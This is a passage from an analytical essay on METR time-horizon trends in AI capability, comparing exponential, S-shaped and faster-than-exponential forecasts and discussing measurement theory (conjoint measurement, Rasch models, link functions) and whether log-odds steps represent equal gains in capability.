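Suppose ability rises by 1.2 logits a year and each doubling of human time adds 0.6 logits of difficulty, so horizons double every six months. If instead each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes adds only 0.1 logits, the horizon crosses that range in four months instead of almost two years. It then goes back to doubling every six months. On a chart, this would look like a burst of progress, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

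Such a burst largely doesn't show up in METR's published horizons, because the logarithms of those horizons closely track ability. The horizons' exponential growth is therefore good evidence that ability has risen steadily, but weaker evidence that the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially at every stage.

A steeper difficulty curve slows horizon growth. If each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours added 1.2 logits of difficulty, horizons would double once a year after that point. If difficulty rose in proportion to human time itself, steady ability growth would make the horizon grow linearly, by the same number of hours every year. Nguyen and Fithian sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again beyond one day, and note that a straight-line fit would not show the second bend.

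### When ability growth changes

Ability may not keep rising at the same rate, particularly if companies stop increasing their computing power so quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a model in which horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the time the horizon takes to double. Under OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, a one-month horizon at 80% success would in some cases arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The experimental evidence for this proportionality is limited, and the delay would be smaller if better training methods made up for slower growth in computing power.

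Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they measured errors in minutes, so the longest horizons counted most. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which give equal weight to equal ratios.

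Later models have ruled out this curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. Leading horizons in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, so an inflection point then would put the maximum between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used to fit the curve, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first suite.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies one S-curve for the underlying language model by another for reasoning. While a technology is new, its curve multiplies the horizon by a steady factor each year, but later it barely increases it. Horizon growth can therefore look exponential as long as new technologies replace those levelling off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning. Each curve can at most double after its inflection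 point, so without another breakthrough the horizon could grow at most fourfold after June 2026. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that limit in about seven months. Ge and colleagues use the model to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

### How a falling slope makes horizons infinite

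The horizon is e^(a/β), so it grows without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose a model's log-odds on a one-minute task are 4 + 2y after y years and its slope is 0.8 − 0.2y. The table compares this model with one whose slope stays at 0.8.

| Years | Slope | Horizon with falling slope | Horizon with constant slope | Success on one-month (167-hour) tasks with falling slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 148 minutes | 148 minutes | 3% |
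| 1 | 0.6 | 367 hours | 30 hours | 62% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 920 years | 367 hours | 98.7% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 million billion years | 4,500 hours | 99.97% |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | 54,000 hours | 99.999% |

At y = 4 the horizon diverges, which means that no task is long enough to bring success down to 50%. The model's performance still improves smoothly. Its log-odds of success on a task of t minutes rise at a constant rate of 2 + 0.2 ln t per year, which is 3.8 logits for one-month tasks and 2 for one-minute tasks. The horizon becomes infinite because success on long tasks is catching up with success on short ones.

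METR's data give little reason to expect this. The models with the longest horizons do have low fitted slopes, but that may just be because the suite has too few tasks that are hard for them.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The best-known argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than that.

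A second argument is that going from a one-year project to a ten-year project may require fewer new skills than going from a one-hour task to a ten-hour project. Someone who can work well for an hour may still need to learn a lot before managing a ten-hour project, including how to plan, keep track of progress and recover from mistakes. The difficulty curve would then flatten as tasks get longer, and the same gain in ability would produce more and more doublings of the time horizon.

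*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, allows for this with a number that Kwa calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If the factor is d, the first doubling takes T months and the inputs to AI progress grow steadily, then n doublings take

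T(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) months

When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months in total. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Factor d | Seven doublings (one working year) | Fourteen doublings (130 working years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 29 months | 71 months | never |
| 1.00 | 25 months | 50 months | never |
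| 0.95 | 22 months | 37 months | 72 months |
| 0.92 | 20 months | 31 months | 45 months |
| 0.90 | 19 months | 28 months | 36 months |

A factor below 1 means that all future doublings together require a finite gain in ability. If the next doubling took 0.58 logits and each one after that took 8% less than the one before, an AI model would need 7.3 more logits to succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length.

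### Catching up with the human slope

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead bases its case on the horizon at which a model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human contractors. If the model is already better on short tasks, this horizon becomes infinite as soon as the model's slope equals the human slope. METR's 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the model's slope falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for it than short ones. The post treats that as unrealistic, and predicts faster-than-exponential growth only in the horizon measured against people.

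In METR's fits at the time, the slope was 0.55 for people, 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. The crossing point was therefore 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Opus 4.5. The author warns against taking the Opus 4.5 figure literally, and Zhao's later slope of 0.80 for that model would put its crossing point at a few days.

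The post also compares an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It scores them with the AIC, a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. For the horizon measured against people, the hyperbola received 99% of the weight. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential received 55% and the hyperbola 45%, so the test barely distinguished them. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found the results quite sensitive to which models were included.

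The hyperbola gave 2 September 2026 as the date when AI models would beat METR's contractors at tasks of every length. If people completed 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% on METR's fitted curve, the date would move to April 2027. Extrapolating the models' slopes directly gave a date of about 2029. The September date has passed, but METR's data can't confirm the prediction, because METR paid its contractors for at most eight hours per task and the human curve is an extrapolation beyond that length.

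### Replies to the infinite-horizon argument

An AI that matches people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon only if the horizon is defined relative to people. METR's contractors completed half of the tasks that lasted about an hour and a half, so an AI that matched them exactly at every length would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. Better-motivated people would do better, but their success rate would still fall on very long tasks.

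METR's way of timing tasks makes this gap wider. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many other mathematicians tried and failed. If human time counts only successful attempts, the proof is a seven-year task, although almost nobody could complete it in seven years. An AI that completed half of such tasks would be far better than people, but its time horizon would still be finite.

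Errors are another reason the horizon may stay finite. If every step carries some risk of a mistake that the AI can't correct, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. Reducing the risk lengthens the horizon, but only eliminating it would make the horizon infinite. Which view is right depends on why models fail long tasks. If they lack certain skills, they could eventually acquire all of those skills. If they make random mistakes, growth can stay exponential for as long as the error rate keeps falling by the same percentage each year.

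Even a sound argument for an infinite horizon would not show when growth speeds up. Horizons could first double ten more times at the present rate. If AI needs an infinite horizon to match people, a forecaster who expected it to match them at, say, a ten-year horizon might even have to predict a later date.

Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential. But in a note on the limits of time horizons for METR (2026), he objects that there is little data on how much faster. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reports that changing the growth factor can move the AI Futures model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the factor.

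Kwa's own model doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the log-odds of automating a piece of AI research rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It also rules out faster-than-exponential horizon growth, but its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. A forecast of rapid automation therefore doesn't require horizons to become infinite, though Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses.

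*AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours by the end of 2025, but that forecast missed. When METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August 2025, tdko called this strong evidence against the curve, because another model would have needed eight times that horizon by December. Even Claude Mythos, the last model on METR's chart in May 2026, reached only 3 hours 6 minutes. A less steep faster-than-exponential curve could still be right.

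### Four trajectories that fit equally well

Moss's reanalysis shows how little METR's data constrain the shape of growth. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, he assumed that difficulty is linear in log human time and tried four shapes for ability over time. If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. If ability grows quadratically, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, though the horizon stays finite at every date. A power law can make doublings speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve makes the horizon level off.

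All four were about equally good at predicting Time Horizon 1.1 data left out of the fit. The table gives the average forecast dates for two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
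| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Moss notes that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The data hardly changed his starting assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

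Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four shapes would fit these badly. He guessed that linear ability and a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the fits were still almost equally good, but a single smooth curve fit poorly around a bend between the older and newer models. The fitted power law also gave no evidence that growth was slower than exponential. So Moss's data show no slowdown, but they aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or faster.

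### How to test for curvature

Curvature in the horizon trend can be too small to detect in past data and still make a large difference later. Suppose horizon growth speeds up steadily from 3 doublings a year to 4 over three years. On a log scale, a straight line through the first and last points would be at most 30% too high in between, which is less than the error in most single horizons. If the speed-up continued at the same rate for another three years, the line would end up too low by a factor of eight.

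An analyst can test for curvature as follows.

1. Take all the horizons from one task suite and one fit with a shared slope. Decide which models to include before looking at the results, for example every model that set a record when it was released.
2. Plot fitted ability against release date, then the corrected horizons from a flexible difficulty curve. If only the horizons bend, the cause is the difficulty curve. If ability bends too, progress itself has changed speed.
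3. Refit with separate slopes and plot each model's log-odds of success at fixed task lengths, such as one hour and eight hours. The gap between these two lines is 2.1β logits. If the lines converge over time, the slope is falling and the horizon could diverge. With a shared slope the lines are always parallel, so that fit can't reveal a falling slope.
4. Fit a straight line, a quadratic and a line with one break to the earlier models, and compare how well they predict the later ones. The break matters because a single speed-up, such as the disputed one in 2024, can look like continuous acceleration.
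5. Repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks, refit every model on it and record the curvature. This allows for errors that the models share, such as an unusually easy group of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, the range that leading models passed through in 2025.
6. Repeat the test without the models near the upper limit of the suite. The 30% correction for errors in human times in Barry's note for METR (2026) would lower the newest points by half a doubling, or about two months of growth, so leaving it out could create a false upward bend.
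7. Report a range for the curvature and a forecast for each end of it. If the range includes zero, an exponential is a reasonable default for the next few doublings, but the forecast should still include the faster and slower curves.

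## Judging whether equal log-odds steps are equal gains in capability

Even with a perfectly accurate conversion, we wouldn't know which scale measures capability in equal steps. If each doubling of the time horizon is worth exactly 5 ECI points, and a model scoring 150 has a horizon of 137 minutes, then models scoring 140 and 130 have horizons of 34 and 8.6 minutes. The step from 140 to 150 is the same size as the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI, but four times as large in minutes.

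### How order can produce equal steps

Weight is easy to measure in equal steps because we can put two objects on a scale together and add their weights. We can't combine two abilities like this. The theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, avoids this problem because it needs only the order of results that depend on two things, such as a model's ability and a task's difficulty.

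The table shows made-up success rates for three models on three tasks.

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 45% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The theory's first condition is monotonicity, which means that the models rank in the same order on every task and the tasks rank in the same order for every model. This table meets that condition.

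The second condition is double cancellation. Suppose success depends on ability minus difficulty. Model A does better on the medium task than B does on the easy one, so A's lead over B in ability is larger than the step in difficulty from easy to medium. Model B does better on the hard task than C does on the medium one, so B's lead over C is larger than the step from medium to hard. A's lead over C must then be larger than the step from easy to hard, and A should do better on the hard task than C does on the easy one. But A scores 45% and C scores 50%, so no set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever curve converts the differences into success rates. If A scored 60% on the hard task, the table would pass this test.

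The same comparisons can show that two gaps in ability are equal. If A's lead over B and another model's lead over C each exactly offset the step from easy to medium, the two leads are the same size. With enough models and tasks, and some technical conditions, this gives an interval scale.

*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) presents the Rasch model as a version of this theory that allows for chance. The model's probabilities always satisfy both conditions because they depend only on ability minus difficulty. The paper also checks two datasets for violations of double cancellation, using the more demanding form of the test. In records of 490 released prisoners, 24% of the testable three-by-three tables failed. In an intelligence test of Danish recruits, which Rasch had considered a good fit to his model, 11% failed. Some groups of recruits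 had as few as 10 people, so chance could explain some of the failures. An earlier study of loudness had found failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

Perline and colleagues also used a computer program to search for the curve that made each dataset most nearly additive. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.99 or more with those from the Rasch model. But the correlation was slightly higher for the prisoners, whose data fitted worse, so a high correlation is not evidence that the data are additive.

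People can't attempt the same question repeatedly without remembering it, so the success rates came from groups of people with the same total score. That grouping is justified only if the Rasch model already holds. AI models can start afresh on each attempt, so their success rates can be measured without assuming the Rasch model. The standard error of each success rate would be at most 5 percentage points with 100 runs per task, but it can be 20 points with METR's six.

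### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that his field has mostly skipped such tests. He introduced the argument in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) and developed it in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008). Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities and traits, assume that these attributes are quantities, when the evidence may show only that people can be ranked. A good fit to an item response model doesn't establish that an attribute is a quantity, since test designers usually drop the questions that fit badly. Michell would not object if researchers said openly that this assumption still needs testing.

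Michell also points out a paradox. If chance played no part, each model would always solve tasks up to some difficulty and never solve harder ones. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, gives the order of the models and tasks but not the distances between them. Removing error normally makes a measurement more precise, but here it would remove the equal steps. Michell concludes that the steps may come from the error rather than the ability.

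Lewis replies in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a task with a sharp threshold carries less information than one with a gradual curve, so removing the gradual part may not improve the measurement. He accepts that this argument holds only if the gradual curve reflects ability and not noise. That is doubtful for METR's data, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail. Much of the smoothness of METR's success curves must therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length, so the size of a logit on METR's suite depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

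*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) is the main defence of psychometrics. They point out that researchers often reject item response models that fit badly. Checking a model's fit tests several assumptions together, including that ability is a quantity, that the test measures a single ability, and that the curve has a particular shape, but scientists rarely test any hypothesis alone. They also argue that an ability can exist even if the data aren't additive. For example, a question might mislead the strongest students into looking for a more complicated answer and still provide some evidence of ability.

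Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models. Borsboom and Mellenbergh make a good case that a model can be useful without passing the conjoint tests. But this doesn't help anyone judge whether two gains in ability are equal, because that depends on one assumption that can't be confirmed by testing the model's assumptions together.

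### How the link function sets the steps

The link function is the curve that turns ability minus difficulty into a probability of success. Suppose a model scores 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% in four successive years on questions of equal difficulty. The table shows each year's gain under four link functions, with the first gain set to 1.

| Gain | Logistic | Normal | Constant risk | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
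| 50% to 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% to 95% | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.13 |

For the same scores, progress speeds up under the logistic curve and slows down under the normal one. The constant-risk column uses Ord's original formula for success on long tasks, an asymmetric link function that rises quickly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly.

The logistic curve fits chess results better than the normal one, but AI benchmarks have too few reliable scores near 0% and 100% to distinguish even a logistic curve from a straight line. The ECI's equal steps also have no basis unless the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape, after allowing for difficulty and slope, and Lewis doubts that they do.

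Even if an analyst knew the right link function, one choice would remain. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes that any order-preserving transformation of an ability gives an equally valid model, provided the rest of the equation changes to match. METR's equation is an example:

σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = h^β/(h^β + t^β)

The left side subtracts the logarithm of the task's length from the logarithm of the horizon, while the right side uses the horizon and task length directly. Both give the same predictions, so task results can't show whether the horizon or its logarithm is the true scale of capability. Conjoint measurement gives equal steps only after the analyst decides that ability and difficulty combine by addition or subtraction, and multiplication or division would work just as well.

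Mokken scaling doesn't require choosing a link function. It assumes only that the chance of success on every task rises with ability and that the curves for different tasks don't cross. The made-up table above is compatible with both assumptions, even though it fails double cancellation. But Mokken scaling gives only the order of the models' abilities, so models C, B and A could have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 100.

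### Lewis's case against every vertical axis

Lewis wants a vertical axis on which one unit always means the same improvement in capability, and argues that no current measure provides one. His objection would apply even if a set of benchmarks fit the Rasch model perfectly. Equal steps on the resulting scale would be equal changes in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but skill at answering mathematics questions may not rise in proportion to skill at mathematics, and "AI capability" is even vaguer. A loose relationship between scores and capability is enough to infer that a higher-scoring model is probably better, but comparing the sizes of two gains requires an almost exact one.

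He gives a similar example for Elo. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect 1% differences will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only 50% differences will choose almost at random. If Elo ratings were based on who gets hired, Alice's lead would be much larger with the first employer, although neither person's productivity has changed.

Lewis compares the time horizons of two versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained between them would exceed all earlier progress in AI. This would be true even if real work were, for instance, ten times harder than METR's tasks, because multiplying every horizon by a constant doesn't change the comparison. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about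 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

The example partly depends on an uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6, and Lewis acknowledges that at 80% success the same step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. More importantly, any quantity that more than doubles gains more than its whole previous total. Computing power has more than doubled many times, and nobody concludes that we are measuring it wrongly. The comparison is a good reason not to equate horizons with capability in the everyday sense, but it doesn't show that the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of it.

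### Replies to Lewis

One reply is that a time horizon can be useful without measuring general capability, because human time has a meaning outside the statistical model. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an external scale the key idea of METR's plot. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* raises many of Lewis's doubts about benchmark scores but is less critical of horizons, because they estimate a real-world quantity. By contrast, a 20-point jump in accuracy on 300 mathematics problems might mean only that the model learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

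Human time may still be a poor guide to economic value. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity went from a 20% loss to perhaps a 20% gain.

Bradley–Terry strength is more plausibly a true scale, but it measures winning, which is narrower than capability. Lewis credits Ord with persuading him that strength is a ratio scale for winning. It has a true zero, because a competitor with zero strength always loses. Winning is most of what we mean by being good at chess, but on Arena it means winning votes, so strength there measures popularity with voters.

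Epoch AI defends the ECI more directly, describing the scale as linear and saying that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI points. That caveat is sound, but the claim about equal impressiveness is hard to support. In the Rosetta Stone estimates, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Sparse data on the oldest models could explain the mismatch, as could the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the later improvement more gradual.

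Hernández-Orallo proposes a new scale instead. In his test, models continue a sequence, and the difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the underlying rule plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. The scale's zero and unit don't depend on how other models perform, but they do depend on the language model used to calculate the bits. Each extra bit doubles the computation needed to search for the rule, so it is still an open question whether equal gains in capability correspond to equal increases in bits or in computation. This is the same question as whether to use the logarithm of the time horizon or the horizon itself.

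### Which claims survive a change of scale

Rescaling a measure of capability can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the models in the same order. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI researchers to specify which of these changes leave their claims intact. The table does this for some typical claims.

| Claim | Still true on the new scale? | Reason |
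|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Yes | It uses only the order |
| Model B reached model A's level six months later | Yes | It uses only the order and the calendar |
| An ECI of 150 corresponds to a horizon of 137 minutes | Yes | It matches two levels, whatever we call them |
| The horizon doubled | Yes | It is a claim about human time |
| The odds of completing this task doubled | Yes | It is a claim about success rates |
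| Model A improved on B by more than B improved on C | Not necessarily | It needs equal steps |
| Capability is growing faster than before | Not necessarily | It needs equal steps |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | Not necessarily | It needs equal steps and a true zero |

Time lags let an analyst compare rates of progress without assuming that equal log-odds steps are equal gains in capability. If open models trail the leaders by 12 months one year and 6 months the next, they are catching up, whichever scale is used to measure capability.

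Sudden accelerations also depend less on the choice of scale than gradual ones do. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight trend into a curve, but it can't remove a sharp bend. Only a scale with its own sharp bend at the same ability level could do that, and Lewis suspects that the switch to new benchmarks in 2024 created one. Comparing leading models with weaker ones would help test this. If both groups sped up on the same date, at different ability levels, the cause was probably real progress. If the weaker group sped up only later, when it reached the level where the leaders had sped up, the scale is more likely to be the cause.
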